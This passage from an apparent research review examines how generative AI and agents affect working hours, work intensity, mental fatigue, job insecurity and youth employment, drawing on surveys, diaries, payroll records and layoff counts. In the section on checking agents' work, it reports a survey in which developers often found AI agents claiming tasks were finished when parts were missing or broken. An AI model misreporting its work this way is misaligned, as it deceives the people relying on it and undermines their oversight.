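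Jiang and colleagues also tested the three explanations their model of effort offers for longer hours: higher productivity, closer monitoring and weak bargaining power. On productivity, hours and wages in diaries from 2004 to 2023 were both higher in occupations where AI patents seemed to complement human work. The increase in hours after ChatGPT was about twice as large in the occupations that generative AI complemented most, although this difference could be due to chance.

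To test the effect of monitoring, the researchers used the shift to remote work in 2020, well before ChatGPT, in 65 occupations that people could do from home. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to AI surveillance was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week among employees, but with no detectable change among the self-employed, as the model predicts. Because the test concerns software that monitors people, it provides little evidence about assistants that help them write.

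The evidence on bargaining power comes from the diaries since 2004. Where employers struggled to keep skilled staff, the increase in hours from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure was 2.9 hours smaller. Employees in more exposed jobs also rated their employers 0.026 points lower on Glassdoor's scale of 1 to 5, or about 0.02 standard deviations. If these employees were losing several hours of leisure a week to AI, their reviews barely reflected it.

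It is hard to believe that ChatGPT caused the 3.75-hour increase. The diaries end in 2023, when many people were only starting to use it, and they do not show who used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's earlier survey found that 40% of Danes in the 11 exposed occupations had tried ChatGPT for work by late 2023. A generous assumption for the United States is that the share of users was 40 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th. If only users' hours changed, each user would then have had to work 9.4 extra hours a week to produce the average increase. With a 20-point gap, the figure would be almost 19 hours.

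AI could also lengthen the hours of people who don't use it, for example if a manager raises everyone's quota after a few colleagues speed up. The effect on each user would then not need to be as large. But only about 4% of Danish non-users reported extra work because of chatbots, even a year later.

The American estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. At the lower end, and assuming the same generous gap in use, each user would have worked just over two extra hours a week, which is easier to believe. The direction of the result could therefore be right even if its size is greatly exaggerated.

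Part of the imprecision comes from the diaries. Each covers one day, and the researchers multiply the hours worked that day by seven. A caseworker who describes an eight-hour Tuesday counts as working 56 hours a week, and one who describes a free Sunday counts as working none. These errors largely cancel out across thousands of people, but they leave a lot of noise in a comparison of only two years.

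Average hours can also rise without anyone working a longer day. The sample includes unemployed people, listed under their last occupation, so the average would rise if more people in exposed occupations had jobs or happened to be working on the day of the diary. In the data from 2004 to 2023, the link between AI exposure and hours remained after Jiang and colleagues excluded the unemployed. That makes this explanation less likely in general but doesn't rule it out for 2023.

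In the longer data, which cover two decades, a rise in AI exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile within the same occupation went with about 1.15 more hours of work a week. If hours in exposed occupations were already rising before ChatGPT, some of the increase in 2023 may have continued that trend, and a comparison that starts in 2022 cannot separate the earlier trend from any effect of ChatGPT.

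### How far the three studies can be reconciled

Each study misses something that another could detect.

| | Korean survey | Danish survey and payroll | US time diaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Workers' own reports | Workers' own reports | Unknown; only the occupation's exposure |
| Breaks | An estimate from reported hours | Only what people expect to do | Short breaks probably count as work |
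| Unpaid evening work | Only if people include it in their weekly hours | Probably absent from payroll | Included if it falls on the diary day |
| Period | May and June 2025 | Up to December 2024 | 2022 and 2023 for the ChatGPT comparison |

Suppose the caseworker saves an hour and a half a week on letters, and spends half an hour of it on longer breaks and the rest on disputed claims. Her quota has also gone up, so she works an extra hour at home on Wednesday evening. In the Korean survey, she might report saving 90 minutes on letters and forget the time she added elsewhere, which would make all 90 minutes look like leisure. In Denmark, she would choose "other tasks", and her payroll record would still show a 40-hour week. An American diary would show the extra hour only if the interviewer asked about Wednesday.

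The Korean and Danish findings are fairly easy to reconcile. Both studies found that users saved 3% to 4% of their working hours, and they differ mainly in their questions about how workers used that time. Workers probably divide it between breaks and other tasks, though neither study measured the split. Local conditions may matter too. Suh and Oh cite fixed quotas as a reason to take breaks, and workers in a Danish office with a backlog would have less opportunity to take them.

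The American result is harder to reconcile with the others. Unpaid evening work might not appear in Danish payroll records, but most Danish users said that chatbots had not increased their workload at all, and several extra hours a week would be hard to miss. The randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot is also weak evidence against longer hours, because people with access spent slightly less time on email outside working hours.

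Collective agreements cover about 81% of Danish workers and may protect them from longer hours, which could partly explain why hours rose in the United States but not in Denmark. But too few Americans used ChatGPT in 2023 for it to have caused such a large increase. The Korean and Danish estimates of time saved are better evidence of what happens to AI users, even though they rely on workers' own judgement. The American diaries are better evidence that hours have grown in AI-exposed occupations than that AI assistants caused the growth.

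A stronger study would give an AI assistant to a random half of a workforce and have everyone keep diaries that include breaks and evening work, starting before the rollout. Researchers could use software logs to track who used the assistant and how often. The study would also reveal whether people who take the saved time as breaks are less exhausted than those who fill it with other tasks, which matters more for their wellbeing than how many minutes they save.

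## Observation, interviews and diaries from inside workplaces

To see how AI changes a working day, researchers have watched people at work, interviewed them and asked them to keep diaries. These methods can record details that national records of hours and pay miss, such as a caseworker typing a question to her AI assistant over lunch. These studies cover few people, often at a single employer. They are better at explaining how AI adds to work or lightens it than at showing how common either outcome is.

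### Eight months at a US technology company

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees and broad access to generative AI. They observed work on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and interviewed people from departments such as engineering, product and design. Ye told Counts, published by the university, that they did more than 40 interviews. The researchers asked employees what they now attempted that they would not have tried before AI, and how they felt at the end of the day.

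Ye described three ways in which work intensified. One was that people's jobs got broader, because they took on tasks that had belonged to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. At the insurer, the caseworker might build her own tool for sorting claims instead of asking the IT department.

Work also spread into breaks and evenings, as people sent prompts during lunch, before meetings, or at night when an idea came to them. Sending a prompt takes a minute and may not feel like work, but sending several during lunch makes the break less restful.

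Finally, people kept several tasks going at once, such as by running AI in the background while they sat in a meeting. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the researchers' article that describes employees writing code by hand while AI generated another version, and reviving tasks they had long put off. They felt they had a partner, but had to keep switching their attention and checking the AI's output.

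Other kinds of data could easily miss work done with AI in the evening or during breaks. In the randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot, people with access spent less time on email outside working hours, but that measure doesn't include time spent typing questions to a chatbot. A Korean worker who uses AI for work through lunch might still report the hour as a break.

### How extra effort becomes expected

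Employees at the company often did more without being asked. Ye told Counts that the extra effort can feel exciting at first but may then become the expected standard, which puts people under pressure to do still more.

Suppose the caseworker used to close 20 complaints a day. With the assistant and a few prompts over lunch, she closes 25. After some months, her manager plans the department's staffing around her closing 25 a day. When the complaints are difficult, she can reach that number only by working through lunch, and a colleague who takes the full hour and closes 20 looks slow. Nobody has told anyone to give up a break, and the manager may not know that she reached 25 by working during hers.

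Demands on employees can rise here without anyone planning it, whereas in the principal-agent model an employer gets more effort by deliberately rewarding output more strongly. Managers in the customer support study described something similar, warning that companies commonly raise targets once too many people meet them.

The evidence is stronger for the start of this sequence than for the end. Ye and Ranganathan saw people take on more work, but Ye described rising expectations only as a possibility.

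Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees about a year after it introduced AI. The company did not require anyone to use AI, but it gave staff a five-level "AI maturity model" for rating their own use and hoped they would reach the upper levels. Alami and colleagues found that this pressure and unclear rules about permitted uses made the psychological costs of AI worse. The model measured how people used AI rather than how much they produced, but it meant they could fall behind in a voluntary practice.

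Neither case study can show that AI caused the strain. The US company might have become busier in 2025 anyway, perhaps because of a new product or unfilled vacancies, and there was no similar company without AI to compare it with. Its staff may also be keener on new tools than most office workers. The researchers did not report how many employees worked longer or by how many hours.

Ye and Ranganathan began without a fixed hypothesis, which makes it less likely that they saw only what they expected. But their idea that AI intensifies work came from the same observations that support it, so it still needs to be tested elsewhere. Some news coverage went further than the evidence. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, wrote that the heavier workload at the company led to more burnout. Ye told Counts that people felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. Those feelings could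 lead to burnout, but they are not a measure of it.

### Mixed reactions to the same tool

Ye was most surprised that people talked about momentum when describing individual moments with AI, but sometimes sounded strained when looking back on their work as a whole. A single questionnaire might record either mood, depending on its questions. Diaries can record people's reactions from day to day.

*Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (2026) used diaries from 173 US employees over ten days. On days when people felt that AI supported more of their work, they were more likely to see it as a challenge, meaning a demand that stretches a person. When they did, they also tended to do more innovative work and put more effort into reshaping their own tasks. But people also saw AI-supported work as a hindrance, which was linked to anxiety about being replaced and, in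 turn, to more cynicism about their employer. People with a favorable view of AI systems in general were less likely to see AI as a hindrance.

A diary lets researchers compare each person with herself. Suppose the caseworker rates her worry about being replaced at 2 out of 10 on days with little AI and 4 on days with a lot. A more anxious colleague rates his at 6 and 8. Both worry 2 points more on days with a lot of AI, and the colleague's anxious temperament does not affect that difference. If he used AI less often than she did, a survey comparing the two would wrongly suggest that AI reduces worry.

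The same person can therefore find AI both useful and threatening. The assistant might find an old ruling that helps the caseworker settle a dispute. A few days later, it might settle one by itself, and she might wonder how long the insurer will need her. The averages in the diary study do not show how often people switch between the two reactions, and some may have felt both on the same day.

The comparison also doesn't account for everything that changes from day to day. People may turn to AI when they face a deadline or an unfamiliar problem, and the deadline or problem could itself be stimulating and worrying. Someone in a bad mood may rate both the AI and the employer more harshly.

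Still, opposite reactions could help explain why national surveys often find little average effect on satisfaction. If AI makes some days better and others worse, a question about the job as a whole could show no change.

### The "AI brain fry" survey

In March 2026, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues defined "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity (*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026). Their Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey covered 1,488 full-time US workers. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

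That figure is hard to interpret because it includes everyone who said they had ever had this kind of fatigue, whether for an afternoon or a year. The wording of the question also included the cause, "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools", so workers had to judge for themselves whether AI was to blame. Many people might also say yes if asked whether too much email had ever worn them out.

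How people used AI seems to matter more than whether they used it. People whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose work required little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. People who felt that AI had increased their workload were also more likely to report "brain fry".

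News reports differ on what "oversight" meant. ITPro describes it as directly overseeing AI agents. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of high oversight, and an agent that completes administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. If Rogelberg's interpretation is right, an agent that needs little checking could be less tiring than a chatbot. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that agents in particular exhaust people.

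People who used AI for routine or repetitive tasks had less burnout, but not necessarily less mental fatigue, according to ITPro. The researchers explain that burnout questionnaires mostly cover physical and emotional distress, while brain fry comes from overloading attention and memory. One of them, Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, said the fatigue goes away when people take a break, according to Isarta's *Brain Fry*. A worker could therefore be less burned out than a year ago but still unable to think clearly by late afternoon. The burnout finding also fits the trials of AI scribes, which took over a routine task from doctors and left them less exhausted.

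The survey also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether AI made them more productive. The average was 3.3 for people with one AI tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. Rogelberg wrote that productivity "plummeted" at four tools, but the average rating for people with four or more was still higher than for people with one. The figures compare different people, so they do not show what happens when someone adds a fourth tool.

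Brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26%, compared with 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. These rates are less precise than the overall figure because each is based on fewer people. For example, if 100 marketing staff answered, the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 35%.

Among people with brain fry, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of those without it. They also reported 39% more major errors, according to UNLEASH (2026). Brain fry might make people want to leave, but people in overloaded or badly run jobs may be more likely both to experience it and to want to leave.

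BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) describes the survey as a BCG study, although Axios also credits researchers from the University of California, Riverside. BCG advises businesses on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI wears people out when employers introduce it badly and can relieve them when employers introduce it well. The conclusion may still be correct, but researchers without such an interest need to confirm it.

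### Checking the work of agents

Software developers were among the first to supervise AI agents all day, so most accounts of the experience come from them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Half used agents daily, and 91% used at least two.

| What developers reported about agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents reduced their workload | 83% |
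| Agents reduced the mental effort that tasks required | 72% |
| Agents made coding more enjoyable | 72% |
| Reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding | 59% |
| Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was very or extremely demanding | 58% |
| Uncertainty about whether output was correct and complete was very or extremely demanding | 57% |

Half of the developers said that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The sample does not represent all developers, since the researchers recruited volunteers and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly for being completed suspiciously quickly.

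Checking AI output is tiring partly because it packs more decisions into each hour. A caseworker who takes twenty minutes to write a letter judges three finished letters an hour. If an AI agent drafts 40 letters overnight and she spends three minutes checking each, she judges 20 an hour for two hours, with no easy stretches of typing in between. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) calls this "decision density" and treats it as a source of overload separate from switching between tasks. Another source is the sustained effort of comparing options that all look correct.

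Developers can't rely on an agent's report that its work is done. In Wu's survey, 41% of developers often encountered agents that reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. Yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

Some developers may cope by checking less. Agents often stop to ask permission, for example to run a command or connect to an outside service, and 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Approving requests quickly might make the day easier but a serious mistake more likely, although Wu and colleagues did not test whether the developers who approved most readily were less tired.

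The work of overseeing AI agents seems to be growing. *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026) cites a later report by Anthropic on its own workforce. In that report, the share of agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. These figures are shares of sessions, not of employees' hours, and some of the sessions may have replaced checks that people would otherwise have made themselves.

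### Switching between agents

Running several AI agents can tire people even if the agents make no mistakes. Each time a caseworker switches from one claim to another, she has to remember what she asked the agent to do, what it has already done and what it is waiting for.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once and found that they struggled to coordinate and monitor the agents. The researchers then built a control panel that shows what each agent is doing. People who tried it found it easier to plan and to pick up where they had left off, and they could comfortably supervise more agents. The panel did not make the agents' work easier to check or correct.

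Checking and switching therefore need different remedies. A better control panel might save the caseworker from searching through windows, but she would still have to read every letter. If the panel led her to run eight agents instead of four, she would have twice as much to read.

*Mark Cuban's AI agents were supposed to save him time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the workers who used at least two AI agents in a typical week said that coordinating them took more than 10% of their working hours. That is over four hours in a 40-hour week, and more than the 3% to 4% of working time that Danish and Korean users said generative AI saved them. Agents may save far more time than chatbots, but coordinating them takes up part of the time saved.

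In Wu's survey, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. The correlation was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dissatisfaction could also be the cause, because people who dislike working with agents may find every part of it more demanding.

Personal accounts help explain how someone can enjoy working with AI and still be worn out by it. Willison, a programmer, wrote of getting a great deal done on two or three projects at once but having almost no mental energy left after an hour or two. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, described having more than 50 threads of agent work open on some days and loving it for a couple of months. After a week of such work, Jozefiak no longer wanted to play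 even a strategy game in the evening. Struyf (2026), in *The AI chaos beast in your head*, noticed the strain only when two weeks of cycling relieved it.

People who write publicly about exhaustion are not typical of agent users. But if others have similar experiences, a study of a few weeks could record only the early enthusiasm, and a questionnaire could miss strain that people have not yet noticed.

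### Losing the enjoyable part of the work

People may miss the work AI has taken over even when they are well rested and supervise only one agent. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. In August 2025, they said they used Claude, the company's AI, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier.

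Anthropic's engineers said that, on average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. The rest must have included some tasks they would have enjoyed or at least not minded. Suh and Oh's framework predicts that people gain least when AI takes over such tasks. The engineers could often keep these tasks for themselves, and one reported being less likely to use Claude for more exciting tasks. Someone whose employer expects them to use AI for every task would have less freedom to keep the ones they enjoy most.

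Engineers disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of professional satisfaction. Another had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited, after realising that their enjoyment came from the results. Engineers who enjoyed coding itself seem to have lost more than those who mainly enjoyed the results.

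The engineers also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. Combined with the 59%, that suggests roughly a sixth of everything they did was additional work. Some of it, such as fixing small annoyances they had put up with for years, made their days more pleasant. Ye described the same broadening of jobs, but these engineers mostly spoke of it as a benefit.

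These results are probably biased towards enthusiasm. Anthropic sells Claude, the answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about the tool may have been more likely to reply. The engineers were also using models that are now well over a year old.

Alami and colleagues, by contrast, set out to find psychological costs, so they could not weigh these against benefits. The costs they found included damage to people's identity as skilled craftspeople and a loss of meaning and satisfaction. Nineteen of their 21 interviewees had worked in software for at least ten years and had formed that identity long before generative AI. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* also found that engineers who learned to program before generative AI saw greater changes in their work. Yet the Danish employees rarely opposed AI itself, so a manager who looked only for resistance would have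 missed their sense of loss.

One developer interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) missed being deeply immersed in a problem and compared working with agents to being an air-traffic controller. Constant switching makes the work less enjoyable because it breaks up the long stretches of concentration that made it absorbing. Supervising one agent without interruptions might restore some of that concentration, but not the satisfaction of having written the code.

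Loss is far from universal. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, 2026) found that professional developers were generally satisfied with generative AI, particularly for monotonous and repetitive tasks. In Wu's survey, most developers said that agents made coding more enjoyable. Neither study would include people who gave up coding because they disliked what it had become.

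### Fewer questions for colleagues

When people ask AI for help, they ask each other less. One Anthropic engineer estimated that 80% to 90% of questions now went to Claude. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed, while others had less contact with colleagues. Some were glad not to take up anyone's time, and others disliked being asked "have you asked Claude?" when they wanted to talk to a person.

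Mentoring changed too. A senior engineer found it sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought that they now got better answers and learned faster. Claude can solve a junior engineer's problem, but the senior engineer then misses the pleasure of helping and a chance to notice that a new colleague is struggling.

Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026), in *At What Cost?*, argue that junior developers could lose a way of learning as well as company. Juniors often learn by programming alongside experienced colleagues and having them review their code, and they may not know enough to judge an AI's answer. Teams could also lose their shared understanding of why they built a system the way they did. These are predictions, because the paper sets out a research agenda and has no new data, and the senior engineer had the opposite impression, that juniors now learn faster.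 Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives the worry some support, since developers with AI learned less about a new tool, but none of the participants had a mentor.

AI can also give colleagues something new to talk about. At the Danish company, some experienced users taught others in their teams, and the company set up a central place to share what people had learned. But one employee said that people kept their experiments to themselves for fear of being judged, and another hesitated to share because the rules were unclear. A test engineer found many of the examples colleagues shared irrelevant to testing. Where people hide how they use AI, a beginner may have fewer conversations about the work and no new ones about the tool.

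## Fear of job loss compared with employment records

In the ten-day diary study, employees who saw AI as a hindrance worried more that it would replace them. Job insecurity can harm the wellbeing even of people who keep their jobs. Employment records can help show how well founded the fear of replacement is.

### How insecurity affects health

Since 2023, Gallup has repeatedly asked a panel of US workers how likely it is that new technology, automation or AI will eliminate their jobs within five years. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, compared the same people's answers at different times. When workers thought losing their jobs this way was at least somewhat likely, their burnout was 0.18 standard deviations (SD) higher than when they had no such concern, their engagement was 0.20 SD lower and their job satisfaction was 0.19 SD lower. They were also 4.1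 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job.

The rise in burnout is about a third as large as the reduction that doctors in Wisconsin got from an AI scribe, but people who never use the tool can also fear losing their jobs.

Other changes happening at the same time could explain Gallup's results, though a gloomy temperament can't. If the insurer reorganises the caseworker's department, she may become both exhausted and worried about her job. Exhaustion could also make her more pessimistic.

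Research on job insecurity in general, most of it older than generative AI, also links insecurity to poorer mental health. A meta-analysis of 57 studies that followed people over time, cited in the Serbian study *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Fear of COVID-19*, concluded that insecurity contributes to mental health problems. The effects in single studies tend to be modest. *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms* followed 965 Swedish women aged 35 or under and found that a 1 SD difference in insecurity predicted a difference of about 0.11 SD in depressive symptoms two years later. Depressive symptoms did not significantly predict later insecurity, which suggests that insecurity came first, but the estimate was 0.06, so depression may also make people feel less secure.

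*Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity* used German panel data to compare the same people's health at different times. Their mental and physical health was worse while they worried about their jobs and recovered as soon as the worry ended, but each further spell of insecurity predicted a small lasting decline.

*Work Stress as a Risk Factor for Cardiovascular Disease* describes a meta-analysis of 17 cohort studies in which insecure workers had 1.19 times other workers' risk of heart disease (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.42). If 50 in every 1,000 secure workers developed heart disease, about 60 in every 1,000 insecure workers would. Part of the difference arose because insecure workers tended to be poorer and less healthy to begin with.

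Job insecurity may be as bad for health as unemployment. The systematic review *Is an insecure job better for health than having no job* covers 24 analyses that examined both, and each was significantly associated with poor health in 16 of them. These counts don't show which had the larger effect, but they suggest that insecurity may harm people's health even if they keep their jobs.

AI could also affect mental health without making anyone fear dismissal. For *The dark side of artificial intelligence adoption*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) surveyed 381 employees in South Korea in three waves. Employees who reported more AI adoption at work tended to have less psychological safety, which is the belief that they can speak up or admit a mistake without punishment. Lower psychological safety was associated with more depression. Other differences between workplaces may explain these results, though.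 For example, a harsh employer might both introduce AI quickly and make people afraid to speak up.

### Why polls give such different answers

Recent US polls put the share of people who expect AI or other technology to lead to job losses anywhere from 3% to 71%, largely because the questions differ. Three of the figures below come from Gallup, as reported by Makridis, Kemp (*Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*) and Saad (*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). Two come from surveys by the Pew Research Center, one of workers, which Bailey (2025) summarises in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, and one of all adults, which McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The last comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in *The Fear Gap* (The State of AI, 2026).

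| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, most waves from 2023 to early 2026 | Technology is very likely to eliminate my job within five years | 3–4% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | The same, very or somewhat likely | 18% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | I worry that my job will become obsolete because of technology in the near future | 27% |
| Pew, published February 2025 | AI will mean fewer job opportunities for me in the long run | 32% |
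| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | AI could put me or someone in my household out of work | 53% |
| Pew, June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 71% |

The 18% figure, up from 15% in 2025, comes from a survey of 23,717 employees. According to an April 2026 article in Fortune, the question covered "new technology, automation, robots or AI", so the figure would also include anyone who expects to be replaced by a warehouse robot.

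More people worry about losing their jobs in the near future than think it likely within five years. Both results can be accurate because people can worry about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire. In its August polls, according to its 2023 questionnaire (Gallup, 2023), Gallup asks whether people are "worried or not worried" about each event "happening to you, personally, in the near future". Someone who gives the risk one chance in twenty might truthfully answer "worried" in August and "not likely" in February.

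The household question produces a higher figure partly because it covers more people. If 30% of workers think AI could cost them their job, and partners' fears are unrelated, 51% of two-earner couples will include at least one person who thinks so. The household question also uses the word "could", which is easier to agree with than "likely".

Questions about jobs in general are different from questions about a person's own job. If AI reduced the number of US jobs by 5% over twenty years, everyone who told Pew they expected fewer jobs would be right, yet most workers might never lose a job. The 71% figure is therefore a poor measure of personal insecurity, although headlines often treat it as one.

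Worry has grown on most of these measures. The share of workers who worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose from 13% in 2017 to 22% in 2023, fell to 20% in 2025 and rose to 27% in 2026. The latest poll included about 1,200 adults, but only those with jobs answer this question. If about 600 people answered it in both 2025 and 2026, the seven-point rise between those years has a margin of error of about five points, so worry probably increased, but by an uncertain amount.

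### Dismissal and the value of skills

A worker may keep her job but find that what she knows is worth less. Gallup's questions only partly separate the fear of this from the fear of losing a job. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the August poll, reports that 24% worried about being laid off, slightly fewer than the 27% who worried about obsolescence, and that 21% worried about cuts to their wages or hours. People could choose more than one answer, and those who feared a layoff may have been thinking of a recession instead of AI.

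Asking employees about dismissal can also miss the main risk. In Autor and Thompson's theory, AI that takes over the expert part of a job can lower its pay without eliminating the job. The caseworker could then truthfully say that her job is safe and still have good reason to worry about her pay.

No representative poll in the table includes a direct question about skills losing value. The closest is a survey by the Acceleration Community of Companies (ACC), in which 74% of employees worried more about becoming too dependent on AI than about falling behind in using it. Tilo (2026), in *There's a new 'dominant anxiety' rising from AI use*, quotes the company's conclusion that this fear outweighs even the fear of being replaced, but the 74% figure compares dependence only with falling behind. In addition, worrying about dependence means worrying about losing an ability, which can happen even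 if employers still pay well for that ability.

### Young workers in US payroll records

Polls of employees leave out people looking for work, who are the subject of the best-known evidence that AI may be reducing employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment in each from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

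By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the exposed occupations as in the others, there would have been 110 young workers in them for every 100 at the start, instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employment across all ages rose by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

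Firms reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young people also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups of occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and overtime.

The researchers also used data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with Claude by whether the AI does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude did the task in a large share of conversations, but it did not fall in the same way in occupations where Claude helped the user in a large share of them. This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing beginners' work, and it is the study's most direct evidence of how AI might reduce their employment.

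### Objections to the payroll study

Critics responded to the first version as soon as it came out in August 2025, according to a June 2026 article in Fortune. The latest version tests several rival explanations. The table shows how employment of people aged 22 to 25 changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with the least exposed fifth. The data cover firms that ADP had served since 2018. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

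| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked. Rates were a plausible explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. The adjustment is imperfect, since it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

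Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the gap and leaves a result that could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Alternatively, something else may have hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up at most 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

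Employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which had ended by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level. A return to normal would not explain this further drop, but a separate long-term decline in these jobs could.

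The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical US firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2.2-point gap could have been due to chance. That comparison ends before the most recent decline.

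Finally, the payroll study measures how exposed occupations are to AI, not whether a firm adopted it. In Denmark, the share of young workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. Both findings could be right if employers cut hiring before they adopted AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford where the payroll study's researchers also work, cites other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK. The slowdown in hiring is therefore fairly well established, but how much of it AI caused remains uncertain.

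### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoff counts seem to offer more direct evidence. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman's model, which is not limited to announced layoffs, estimated AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

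Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. Lichtenberg described AI-attributed cuts as having "gone flat", but they rose to 20,992 in November, 28% of all cuts announced that month, according to the Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026).

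From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Over the same period, announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The share attributed to AI therefore rose from about 5% to about 21%.

These cuts are also few compared with normal turnover in the US labour market. Employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026, according to official figures cited by James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. Cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month, equal to 0.7% of the March total.

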